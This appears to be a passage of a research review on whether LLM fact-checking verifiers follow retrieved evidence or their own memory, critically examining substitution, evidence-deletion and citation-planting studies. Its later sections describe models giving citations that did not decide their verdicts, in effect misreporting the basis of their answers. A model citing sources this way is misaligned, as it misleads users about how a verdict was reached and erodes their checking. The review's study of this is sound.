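A simple explanation of these results would be that each model relies on memory to a fixed degree. Suppose a verifier follows contradictory evidence with probability f, whether or not the evidence is accurate. Then CR = f and PR = 1 − f, so the margin is f + (1 − f) − 1 = 0. Changing f changes how much the verifier relies on memory but leaves the margin at zero.

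Gemini 2.5 Flash fits this account almost exactly when it is confident. It kept 56.33% of its right verdicts against false evidence and 56.35% of its wrong ones against accurate evidence. GPT-4o-mini does not fit, since it kept 75.3% of its confident wrong verdicts but only 40.2% of its confident right ones. Sun and colleagues call its profile "stubborn", which suits the first figure but not the second. Llama3-8B has a similar imbalance.

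The prompt can't explain this imbalance by itself. It instructed the verifier to use both the information provided and its "internal knowledge", and to answer only "support" or "refute". These instructions encourage a verifier to rely on memory when a passage is unclear, but they were the same for accurate and false evidence. The explanation has to involve some difference between the two sets of claims or between the two kinds of passage.

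One such difference is how directly the passages address the claims. PAVE includes a false claim that Mitt Romney's health care law was bankrupting Massachusetts. The genuine passage says that Romney signed the law nearly five years earlier and that it served as a blueprint for federal legislation. It doesn't mention the state's finances, so a careful reader would choose "not enough information". GPT-4o's false passage describes rising premiums, limited access to care and a public backlash. Neither passage establishes whether the law was bankrupting the state, but the false one is more relevant. A model that wrongly accepted this claim from memory would have little reason to change its verdict after reading the genuine passage.

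Unclear evidence is common in real fact-checking. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites and retrieved web passages for them. About half of the passages took no clear stance or were insufficient to settle the claim. If half of PAVE's genuine passages were similarly unclear, a verifier that followed every clear passage and otherwise used its memory would correct only 50% of its confident errors, even though it never overrode clear evidence. For its correction rate to be as low as GPT-4o-mini's 24.7%, about three quarters of the passages would have to be unclear. Unclear evidence could therefore explain much of the low correction rate, but probably not all of it.

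A further test by Sun and colleagues supports this. They ran two of the models on 3,000 public health claims from the PUBHEALTH dataset. Llama3-8B corrected 73.6% of its confident errors there, compared with 30.8% in the main test. Its persistence rate, the share of confident correct verdicts it kept when given false evidence, was about 30% in both tests. PUBHEALTH has different claims and evidence, but its extra labels, such as "unproven", may also account for part of the increase in corrections. Sun and colleagues describe these results as highly consistent with the main ones, but Llama3-8B's published margin moved from −0.661 to −0.007.

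Mislabelled claims may also be overrepresented among a model's errors. Suppose that 4% of the labels were wrong and that Qwen3-32B judged all of those claims correctly. They would still be counted as errors, and would make up about a third of its total because its error rate was only 12.28%. Good evidence would not change these verdicts to match the labels. This matters less for GPT-4o-mini, whose error rate was about three times as high.

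### Real and generated evidence

Models override documents far less often when the documents plainly contain the answer. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) gave models accurate documents on questions they had answered wrongly from memory. Across six datasets, three open models repeated their old answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. By contrast, models in PAVE kept between 56% and 75% of their confident wrong verdicts.

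The format of the test explains part of this gap. On average, Llama2-7B gave the correct answer 77.0% of the time, repeated its original answer 1.6% of the time, and gave a different wrong answer 21.3% of the time. A two-label test doesn't allow a different wrong answer, so every wrong verdict looks like a return to memory. Kortukov and colleagues also counted any wrong closed-book answer as a conflict, without separating firm memories from guesses, which are probably easier to correct.

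Models were more likely to fail when the wrong answer in their parametric memory also appeared somewhere in the document. This could be a particular problem in fact-checking, since an article that debunks a rumour usually has to repeat it. If a model has learned the rumour as true, the article refuting it would also contain the model's wrong answer.

GPT-4o-mini's tendency to give up correct verdicts, the other half of its pattern, may be partly due to how GPT-4o wrote the false passages. Six of the seven models kept fewer correct verdicts with the semantic version than with the entity version, consistent with what Xie and colleagues had found. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the generated passages may have a regular style or contain unintended changes. They had three people check 100 of the passages, 88% of which gave the intended misleading signal. The remaining 12% slightly inflate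 the persistence rates, because a verifier can keep its correct verdict by reading such a passage accurately.

That check covered only the false passages, so it could not show whether they were clearer or more persuasive than the genuine ones. Comparing persistence with correction requires knowing this. A fairer experiment would have the same writer produce accurate and false passages of equal length for every claim. Lai and Huang (2026) did this in *FutureBench* for questions about news events. GPT-4.1-Mini adopted 82.1% of the false answers and answered 84.2% of the questions correctly when it read true passages. There was no sign of PAVE's imbalance, though the second figure includes questions the model could already answer from memory.

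Artificial evidence can also make models look worse at using documents than they are. Hagström and colleagues measured how far a passage moved each label's probability in the direction the passage warranted, as a share of how far that probability could have moved. In two artificial datasets, one built with Xie and colleagues' method, refuting passages often moved the probabilities the wrong way, which rarely happened with real evidence. But real supporting passages moved the probabilities less than artificial ones did.

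Their results suggest another possible explanation for GPT-4o-mini's behaviour. In the artificial datasets, models followed supporting passages much more readily than refuting ones. Most of GPT-4o-mini's confident right verdicts in PAVE were refutations, so most of the false passages it was given in those cases supported the claim. If its confident errors were mainly false claims it had accepted, the accurate passages would mostly have been refuting ones. A tendency to follow supporting evidence would then make the model easy to mislead and hard to correct, even if the weight it gave to memory never changed. Reporting correction and persistence separately for true and false claims would test this.

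### The same conflict in different tasks

The weight a model gives to memory also depends on its task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts constant and changed the task. They first identified answers that each model gave consistently across several wordings of a question. They then paired each question with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, one that contradicted it plausibly, and one that contradicted it absurdly. For a question about what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction might be that Mars's gravity caused them, and the absurd one that a dance party did.

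Contradictions made little difference when the task was only to copy the relevant sentence from a passage, but they lowered accuracy for all six models in every task that required knowledge. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025), scored about 31 points lower with absurd contradictions than with passages that agreed with its memory when told to answer only from the passage. When told to answer only from memory, it scored 89.2% with agreeing passages, 33.7% with plausible contradictions and 71.8% with absurd ones.

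GPT-5.2 therefore still relied on the source it was supposed to ignore, whether that was memory or the passage. Stronger instructions changed the scores, but the model still did better when the passage agreed with its memory than when the two conflicted. None of the tasks was fact-checking, but the one that allowed only the passage resembles Deng and colleagues' instruction to check claims strictly against the evidence. PAVE's prompt allows both sources, so its correction rates may not apply to a verifier with a stricter prompt. However, the GPT-5.2 results make it unlikely that a stricter prompt would remove the problem.

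Sun, Bai and Dredze also separated two features that Xie and colleagues' passages combined. They added an explanation of the contradiction to some plausible passages and repeated the text of others until they reached a similar length. Repetition helped models answer from the passage about as much as the explanation did, or more. Long generated evidence may therefore influence models partly because it states the same answer several times.

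The marking model's memory can also distort the scoring of these experiments. When answers are free text, researchers often ask another language model to mark them. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.79, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.90. In one case, the passage said that people could treat a toothache at home and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The answer repeated this advice and so matched the reference answer, "Yes", but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was harmful. PAVE avoids this problem by using fixed labels.

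The apparent size of the effect can depend on which model scores the texts. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested models that turn structured data, some of it deliberately false, into prose. When Kimi K3 was the scorer, chosen because it agreed best with human annotators, texts based on false data scored 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than those based on true data. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview was the scorer, the difference was three to four times as large.

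## What happens when the evidence is removed or made irrelevant

An experimenter can also remove the passage that settles a claim instead of altering it. A verifier that depends on evidence should then switch its verdict to "not enough information". If it still answers "supported" or "refuted" when nothing left in the input justifies that answer, it is probably relying on memory or on the claim's wording.

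In the Brackwater example, the experimenter would delete the 2025 council report naming Owen Pryce as mayor and leave passages on another subject, such as the town's parks. A verifier that still accepted the claim about Pryce would be factually correct, but its verdict would be an override because the remaining passages don't support the claim. Removing evidence can therefore expose the problem even when the model's memory is correct.

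### Missing details and random premises

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) deleted a whole sentence of evidence or a small part of one, such as a date, an adverb or a subordinate clause. One FEVER claim gives North Vietnam's dates as 1945 to 1978, while the evidence gives 1945 to 1976. Without the clause with the dates, the evidence sentence only describes North Vietnam as a state in Southeast Asia, which doesn't settle the claim. They deleted words rather than replacing them because a new word can itself affect the verdict.

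They trained BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT, on FEVER, HOVER and VitaminC, and used only claims that all three classified correctly with the full evidence. After deleting parts of the evidence, they picked 1,000 cases in which all three models still classified it as sufficient, 1,000 in which all three classified it as insufficient, and 1,000 in which the models' outputs differed. Annotators then judged whether the remaining text was enough, without using outside knowledge.

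The annotators agreed with the models in 972 of the 1,000 cases where all three classified the evidence as insufficient, but disagreed in 430 of the 1,000 where all three classified it as sufficient. The sample contains equal numbers of each outcome, so that 43% isn't a general error rate. The models failed most often when a whole sentence had been deleted, in 156 of 200 cases for HOVER and 119 of 200 for FEVER, compared with about a quarter of cases for smaller deletions. HOVER's claims require evidence from multiple pages, and a model may fail to detect that one piece is missing.

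The models detected missing dates most often (63% of the time) and missing adverbs least often (21%). Some of the adverb cases are debatable. For example, one claim is that a writer "heavily revised" a screenplay, and with "heavily" deleted, the evidence still shows that the writer revised it. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models relied either on patterns in the claims or on world knowledge from their original training, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

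McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, measured the models' memory directly. Their task was natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the conclusion, true. It is close to fact-checking, with the premise as the evidence and the conclusion as the claim. They worked with short sentences that each link two things, and ran the experiment in three steps:

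1. Ask the model whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown, without any premise.
2. Replace the premise's verb phrase with a random one that fits the same kinds of names. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" becomes "George Bush resided in Texas", while the conclusion remains "George Bush is a politician from Texas".
3. Ask whether the new premise entails the conclusion. The answer should almost always be no.

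They then compared how often each model wrongly said yes, depending on its answer in the first step:

ratio = P(yes | model judged the conclusion true) / P(yes | it did not)

The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B, 2.0 for PaLM-540B and 2.2 for GPT-3.5, whose underlying rates were 41.3% and 18.8%. McKenna and colleagues call this tendency attestation bias, where "attested" means that the model's training text probably contained the conclusion. LLaMA and PaLM were trained only to predict text, so later training to follow instructions can't be the cause.

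A random premise can support the conclusion by chance, in which case "yes" is correct. In a manual check of the new pairs, 86.6% had no entailment, 9.6% had one and 3.8% were undecided. If these accidental entailments were spread evenly, they would raise both rates and couldn't create the gap. To produce all of GPT-3.5's gap, they would have to make up about 28% of the pairs whose conclusion the model judged true and none of the others. They may have widened the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

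Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped. The two rates fell to 39.0% and 17.6%, so their ratio stayed at 2.2.

The names in a sentence help trigger the model's memory, as a further test by McKenna and colleagues shows. They kept the original premises, which did entail their conclusions, and changed only the names. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 75.7% with placeholders such as "location X", 66.5% with rarely mentioned names and 55.3% with common ones. The logic and the rest of the wording were unchanged, so much of the original score depended on what the model associated with the original names.

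Memory wasn't the only cause of false affirmations. When placeholders replaced names, the models still accepted some random premises as entailing the conclusion. They did so 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the premise's verb phrase was rarer in ordinary text than the conclusion's. Specific terms tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often entails a more general one ("sprint" entails "run"), so frequency can serve as a crude guide to entailment.

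Later experiments found attestation bias in newer models. *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the random-premise test on four models, including Llama-3-70B and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. False affirmations were 19 to 33 percentage points more common when the model judged the conclusion true. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3-70B did well when the correct label agreed with their memory and scored close to zero when it didn't. These results are not independent confirmation of the original finding, because three researchers worked on both papers and the original study.

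### Deleting whatever the model cites

The random-premise test only asks whether a model affirms a conclusion, so it can't detect claims that a model refutes from memory. Deng and colleagues tested both verdicts, and used the verifier's own citations to decide what to delete. Their method, Fact-Ablated Evaluation, is a loop:

1. Give the verifier a claim and a set of sentences, S⁰. Record its verdict and the sentences it cites, E⁰.
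2. Delete the cited sentences, which leaves S¹ = S⁰ \ E⁰.
3. Ask for a new verdict on the same claim from S¹, and record the new citations.
4. Delete those as well, and continue for four rounds of deletion.

The researchers used only claims whose correct label was "supported" or "refuted", and kept scoring answers against that label after the deletions. Falling accuracy is therefore the desired result, and an ideal verifier's accuracy would drop to zero after the first round of deletions.

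Let a₀ be the accuracy before any deletion and aᵣ the accuracy after round r. The share of the starting accuracy that remains is gᵣ = aᵣ / a₀. The three metrics are

Immediate Sensitivity: IS = 1 − g₁

End-State Retention: ER = 1 − g₄

Ideal Offset: IO = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4.

On all three metrics, a higher score means greater dependence on evidence, although the name "End-State Retention" suggests the reverse. IS covers the first deletion, ER covers the last, and IO averages over all four rounds.

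Without extra training for fact-checking, Llama-3.1-8B started at 83.08% accuracy on FEVER. Its IS was 43.79%, so its accuracy fell to about 46.7% after one round (83.08 × (1 − 0.4379)). Its ER was 67.85%, so after four rounds, when it had lost everything it had cited in four successive answers, it still gave about 26.7% of the claims their original correct label (83.08 × (1 − 0.6785)). Its IO was 62.83%, so its accuracy averaged about 37% over the four rounds.

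The same calculation gives the figures for the other models and datasets. SciFact contains scientific claims with research abstracts as evidence, and Check-COVID contains claims about COVID-19. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent at the start, after one round and after four rounds.

| Model | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83 → 47 → 27 | 83 → 43 → 6 | 69 → 44 → 19 | 83 → 46 → 6 |
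| GPT-4o-mini | 87 → 39 → 19 | 83 → 31 → 1 | 65 → 16 → 2 | 89 → 30 → 2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82 → 33 → 14 | 77 → 29 → 2 | 63 → 28 → 11 | 84 → 39 → 6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83 → 27 → 4 | 76 → 20 → 0 | 52 → 10 → 0 | 84 → 26 → 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81 → 20 → 1 | 77 → 18 → 2 | 49 → 13 → 2 | 80 → 23 → 3 |

Nearly all the lost accuracy came from answers of "not enough information". Deng and colleagues counted direct switches between "supported" and "refuted", which would suggest guessing. The average rate of these switches never exceeded 2.98%.

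### Whether memory outweighs the evidence

Deng and colleagues conclude from these results and some measurements inside the network that off-the-shelf models rely more on their parametric knowledge than on the evidence. The table doesn't support a claim that strong. If parametric knowledge were the main source of correct verdicts, and models used it freely when evidence was missing, more than half of those verdicts should stay correct after the deletions. After one round, this is true only of Llama-3.1-8B. After four rounds, no model kept more than a third of its starting accuracy on any dataset, and in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset it kept less than a tenth.

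Outside FEVER, only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B had sizeable remainders, both on Climate-FEVER. The larger remainders on FEVER may be due to its popular topics, which models tend to remember well, or to supporting sentences that were not deleted.

One weakness of the method is that it can leave supporting evidence in the input. In its first answer on FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B cited 69.4% of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence. The rest remained in the input for the next round, and some could still have settled the claim. Annotators also hadn't marked every useful sentence, since FEVER only required them to find enough evidence. If a verifier cites nothing, or cites a sentence number that doesn't exist, the loop deletes nothing, and the same evidence can remain until the final round. Deng and colleagues observed both kinds of answer and acknowledge that they can't guarantee the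 removal of all the evidence.

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on FEVER fell gradually from 47% to 27% as more sentences were deleted, which suggests that some of its verdicts relied on evidence left in the document. Deleting sentences removes that evidence but doesn't change what the model remembers. A shorter document might also make a model more likely to abstain, though, so the decline can't show how many of the surviving verdicts came from memory. Comparing those verdicts with the model's closed-book verdicts on the same claims would help, but none of the three metrics does this.

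IO also uses raw accuracy without dividing by the starting value, which can change how models rank. On Climate-FEVER, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a higher IO score than GPT-4o-mini (94.12% against 92.80%), which suggests that it depended slightly more on the evidence, but it also started with fewer labels right (48.62% against 65.49%). As a share of starting accuracy, Gemini kept an average of 12.1% over the four rounds and GPT-4o-mini 11.0%, which reverses their order. A verifier that answered "not enough information" to every claim would get a perfect IO score without judging any claim correctly.

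### Leaving only unrelated passages

Replacing all the evidence at once makes it less likely that some relevant evidence remains. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) did this with 300 claims from AVeriTeC. In one version, the verifier received the answers that fact-checkers had gathered for the claim, mixed with answers gathered for other claims. In the other, it received only answers for other claims, chosen because they shared vocabulary with the claim. The prompt told the verifier to use only the material supplied and not to fill gaps with memorised knowledge.

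When given the right evidence, Qwen 3.5 9B reached a definite verdict on 203 claims and Qwen 3.5 27B on 146. When given only unrelated passages, the 9B model still reached a definite verdict on 43 claims (14% of the sample) and the 27B model on 21 (7%). These verdicts were too accurate to be random guesses. They matched the fact-checkers' label in 27 of the 43 cases (63%) and 17 of the 21 (81%), whereas always answering "refuted" would match it for 35% of the full sample.

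Pavlíček and colleagues do not call this a clean error rate, because a passage collected for one claim may be relevant to another. A model can also misread an irrelevant passage as evidence. They saw this in a more elaborate system, in which one set of prompts proposes quotations and another checks them. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the system found a passage about a prank website called React 365. It took this as the source of the claim and returned "refuted", although the passage was about a different story and shared only the number. Counting every definite verdict as reliance on memory would have misclassified this one.

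A low count can be misleading too. Qwen 3.5 27B also answered "not enough information" to 151 of the 300 claims when it had the right evidence, and it got fewer claims right than the 9B model (156 compared with 186). One claim was that two named men had received eight-month sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. The 9B model accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, while the 27B model answered "not enough information". A verifier that gives this answer so readily will do well in any removal test, whether or not it is good at noticing missing evidence.

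The same trade-off appeared in the experiment by Atanasova and colleagues. Of their three models, ALBERT was the best at detecting missing evidence and the worst at recognising when the remaining evidence was still enough, while BERT showed the opposite pattern. Results after removal therefore need to be compared with results on the full evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an accuracy of 49% on Climate-FEVER before any evidence was removed, so some of its apparent dependence on evidence may have been a general tendency to judge evidence insufficient.

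Other systems rarely identify insufficient evidence, even when no evidence has been removed. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". Such a system may keep its verdict after evidence is deleted because it seldom abstains, even if it has no parametric knowledge of the claim.

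### What removal and substitution each detect

Two hypothetical verifiers show why a model can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Both learned in training that Owen Pryce was mayor of Brackwater in 2025, and both accept that claim when given the genuine council report.

| | Report deleted | Report altered to name Ines Lind |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | "Supported" | "Refuted" |
| Verifier B | "Not enough information" | "Supported" |

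Verifier A would pass a substitution test because it follows the evidence when it has some, even though it falls back on memory when it has none. Verifier B abstains when it has no relevant passage, but when it has one, it returns its remembered verdict regardless of what the passage states. It would get a perfect result in Fact-Ablated Evaluation because its accuracy would fall to zero when the report was removed. That drop would show that the report's presence mattered, but not that its content decided the verdict.

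Removing the evidence shows whether the model would have given the same verdict without it, which is useful for the many claims on which memory and evidence agree. It also avoids having to write false passages. But it can't show whether the model follows a relevant passage or its own memory when the two conflict. Deng and colleagues also count only correct verdicts, so an incorrect verdict that a model repeats from memory through all four rounds never affects their scores.

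GPT-4o-mini's results differ widely between the two kinds of test. On SciFact, Climate-FEVER and Check-COVID, its accuracy fell to less than 4% of its starting level after four rounds of deleting evidence, which suggests that it seldom gives a verdict without evidence. Yet in PAVE it still made about three quarters of its confident errors when given accurate evidence, partly because the prompt allowed it to use memory and did not allow "not enough information" as a verdict.

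## How an explanation can credit evidence that did not decide the verdict

Substitution and removal tests examine the verdict, but a fact-checking system usually also writes an explanation that names its sources. The verifier can cite a retrieved passage in that explanation even if it relied on memory to reach the verdict.

### From a remembered answer to a citation

A verifier might rely on memory to accept the claim that Owen Pryce was mayor of Brackwater in 2025. Its prompt tells it to give a verdict and cite a passage, and the output format has no way to credit memory. A retrieved council report shares the words "Pryce", "mayor" and "2025" with the claim, so the verifier cites the report. Its explanation is the same as if it had based its verdict on the report. This is post-rationalization, which means settling on an answer first and then citing a passage that appears to fit it.

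Some systems are designed to write an answer first and then search for sources. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that these citations can't reflect how the model reached the answer. A verifier that already has the passages in its input and writes its verdict and citations together may cite the passages it used, but this isn't guaranteed.

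Some evidence from inside a model suggests that matching names helps trigger a citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is. They gave the model either a document with the answer or one about something else, and told it to cite the document only if it used it. They then copied internal values from one run into the other. Changing the values at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. Changing the values at the answer itself had less effect than van Dort and Heuss expected.

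Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the process that leads the model to cite a document may run in parallel with the one that produces the answer. They did not trace how the model produced the answer, so this remains a hypothesis. Their documents also make it hard to tell whether the model was matching names or reading the text, because the document that mentioned Uganda also gave its capital. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a better test.

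### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues define a citation as a pair (s, a), where s is a statement the model has written and a is the document it cites. The citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- a is one of the documents the system retrieved;
- a supports s, which makes the citation correct;
- a had a causal effect on s.

One example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and Document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" in every case.

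| Document cited | Source of the answer | Correct citation? | Faithful citation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | Document 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Document 1 | Memory | Yes | No |
| Document 2 | Memory | No | No |

The output is the same in the first two rows. A reader who opens Document 1 finds the capital there in both cases, and so can see only the mistake in the third row.

When a verdict is true and the cited source supports it, the reader loses little even if the source did not decide the verdict. But after confirming twenty such citations, the reader may assume that the verifier bases its verdicts on its sources, and stop checking before reaching a claim on which its memory is out of date. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a study of how well models' explanations match their behaviour, raises a similar concern about user overconfidence.

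Many citation checks don't test whether the cited evidence led to the verdict. *MiniVer-V* (2026), a benchmark for verifying short videos, calls a verdict "faithful" if the model selected at least one piece of evidence that human annotators also selected. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* accepts a "supported" verdict only if the model rated at least one passage as supporting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or more, and reports that the evidence covers the claim. Otherwise it changes the verdict to "not enough information". This rule blocks a "supported" verdict when the model can't point to any passage, but a model that answers from memory and then finds a supporting passage will pass.

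The causal condition is difficult to test when memory and a document would each be enough to produce the verdict. If the verifier accepts the claim about Pryce with or without the council report, deleting the report does not change the verdict, yet the report may still have contributed to it when present. Wallat and colleagues allow for this by expecting a change to the relevant part of a cited document to alter either the statement or how the model reaches it, for instance by making the model rely on memory instead. The second kind of change may not be visible in the output.

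They also propose and test a condition that is easier to observe. If the answer stays the same, adding irrelevant documents should not change its citations.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They used questions from the Natural Questions dataset and proceeded in four steps:

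1. Give the model a question and five retrieved passages, and record its answer with the citations.
2. Copy a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a document that the model had not cited for that phrase.
3. Ask the question again with the altered document among the passages.
4. Check whether the model now cites the altered document for the phrase.

The bare words "Emperor penguin" don't support any statement about penguins, so a model that cites documents for their content should ignore them. Command R+ cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it had previously classified that document as relevant but not cited it, 55% when it had cited the document for something else, and 12% when the document was random.

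Wallat and colleagues summarise these results as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, which overstates what the experiment showed. The 57% is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation. Ordinary passages contain no planted phrases, but they often share words with an answer on the same topic, so the same weakness probably affects everyday citations, though at an unknown rate.

### A repeat with a control

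In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. They told it to use only the five numbered passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each sentence, they copied the four consecutive words with the most letters.

In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage from an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the Ledger article was still in the input.

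They planted words in three kinds of passage: one that the system had retrieved but the answer had not cited, one that the answer had cited for a different sentence, and one from an unrelated question. To find out how much of the result came from the planted words, they compared each run with a control that had no planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

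The table gives this rate for citations attached to the sentence from which the words came.

| Dataset | Retrieved but uncited passage | Passage cited for another sentence | Passage from another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 13.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 19.7% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 10.6% | 2.1% |

The first column shows Khan and Bhuyan's main measure, the rate of unfaithful citations. They describe it as about one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions, which fits Natural Questions and HAGRID. Including QAMPARI, which also uses Wikipedia, brings the figure closer to one in eight. RAGTruth has web passages and longer answers, but Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which of these differences lowered its rate. In the middle column, only RAGTruth has enough questions for a reliable estimate.

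The control matters most for passages that the answer had already cited. When a scorer counts a citation anywhere in the new answer, the model cites these passages in 100% of cases without any planted words, because the researchers chose them for being cited. Planting words lowers the rate to between 79% and 90%, which would look alarming without the control. Wallat and colleagues looked for citations of the particular phrase, so this problem does not necessarily explain their 55%.

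For retrieved but uncited passages, the control rate is always zero because removing the four words restores the original input, and the model repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage. The control therefore can't show whether four unrelated words would also have made the model cite the passage. The models cited passages from other questions in only 0.2% of cases when those passages contained no planted words, which offers some reassurance. Adding four irrelevant words to the same passages would test this directly.

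### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

Both headline figures come from tests on Natural Questions that planted words in an uncited passage, but the studies counted different cases. Wallat and colleagues scored only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer. Khan and Bhuyan scored every case, arguing against this filter because a model often repeats its own words anyway. With nothing planted, the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers.

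The filter explains only part of the gap. If none of the excluded cases had counted as a success, Command R+'s 57% would fall to between 36% and 40%, still more than twice Qwen's 14.0%.

The output format may explain more. Command R+ could attach several documents to one phrase, so it could cite the altered document and keep its original citation. Qwen was allowed only one citation per sentence, so citing the altered document meant dropping the original. Wallat and colleagues also inserted their words into documents that Command R+ had already marked as relevant, while Khan and Bhuyan used any retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. The models differ too, so the figures don't show that larger models are worse at citing or that citations have improved since 2024.

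### Training on correct answers

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train some models to search for information, rewarding them when their final answer matches a reference. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such models, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen model they had already tested. On Natural Questions, the three models' attributable rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, compared with 14.0% for the original model.

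None of the three improved by a detectable amount on any dataset. R-Search got worse on RAGTruth, with a rate of 5.9% compared with 2.9% for the original model. A plausible reason for the lack of improvement is that the reward depends on the final answer and, for R-Search, on some of the search steps, so a wrong citation does not lower the reward.

The experiment could miss moderate improvements, though. Khan and Bhuyan designed it to detect differences of about seven percentage points, which would mean halving the rate on Natural Questions. On RAGTruth, an improvement that large was impossible because the rate started at 2.9%. They also turned off the models' own search and gave them fixed passages to make the comparison fair, so the results don't show how these models cite sources they have found themselves.

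### What a moved citation does not prove

A citation that moves to a passage with matching words is a poor guide to where the answer came from, but that doesn't show the answer came from memory. Qwen could have taken Ledger's role from the article in its input and then chosen the citation by matching words. The answer would then rest on retrieved evidence, and only the citation would be wrong.

Khan and Bhuyan also suggest that citing the altered passage could count as following the prompt. The prompt required the model to answer from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the planted words of the answer. The Batman summary also mentions the Joker, so a lenient reader could combine its last words with the rest and find some support for the answer. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how many of their cases allow this reading.

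Neither planting study included a closed-book or substitution test, which could have helped to settle where the answers came from.

Both studies also used question answering, so their rates may not carry over to fact-checking. A claim already contains most of the words a verifier would need to match, which could make a superficial citation easier. But a verifier that answers "refuted" has to cite something that conflicts with the claim, and matching words won't reliably find that.

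### A verifier that replaced its citation

Deleting the sentences a verifier cites can show that its verdict did not depend on them. Deng and colleagues give an example from FEVER, the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. Llama 3 8B accepted the claim and cited Sentence 1, which supports it. After they deleted that sentence, the model still answered "supported" and cited Sentence 7, which is unrelated.

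A reader who saw only the first answer would find a correct verdict with a correct citation. The second answer casts doubt on the first because it shows that the model could reach the same verdict without the cited sentence and would cite an irrelevant one to justify it.

Memory is a likely source here, since Queen is one of the best-known bands in the world, though another sentence left in the document may also have supported the claim. Deng and colleagues don't report how often verdicts that stay the same after deletion come with an irrelevant citation, so we can't compare that rate with those from the planting studies.

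### Measuring the verdict and the explanation together

A fuller test would record, for the same claims, both what decided the verdict and what the explanation credits. *Walk the Talk?* does this for question answering by comparing the parts of the input that most affect a model's answers with the parts its explanations mention.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, did something similar in law, where an explanation is supposed to name the rule behind a decision. They told seven open models to name the authority they relied on, such as an article of the European Convention on Human Rights. They then replaced that authority with an unrelated one, kept the facts of each case the same, and checked whether the verdict changed. Across the tasks, the models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs, but replacing it changed their verdicts much less often.

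The task closest to fact-checking asks whether a confidentiality agreement contains a particular obligation. Swapping the obligation changed the verdict in 43.3% to 50.0% of cases. The verdict should have changed in only 12 of the 30 cases, because in the rest both obligations had the same correct answer. In those 12 cases, it changed 50.0% to 66.7% of the time.

Sadhu and colleagues read this as a gap between naming an authority and depending on it, but ordinary mistakes could produce the same numbers. The models' accuracy on this task was between 57.7% and 76.7%. If a model is right with probability p on each of two questions with opposite answers, and its errors are independent, its verdicts will differ with probability

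p² + (1 − p)².

That gives 51% for the least accurate model and 64% for the most accurate, close to the observed range. A model that used the right obligation but often assessed it incorrectly would therefore get about the same result as one that did not use it.

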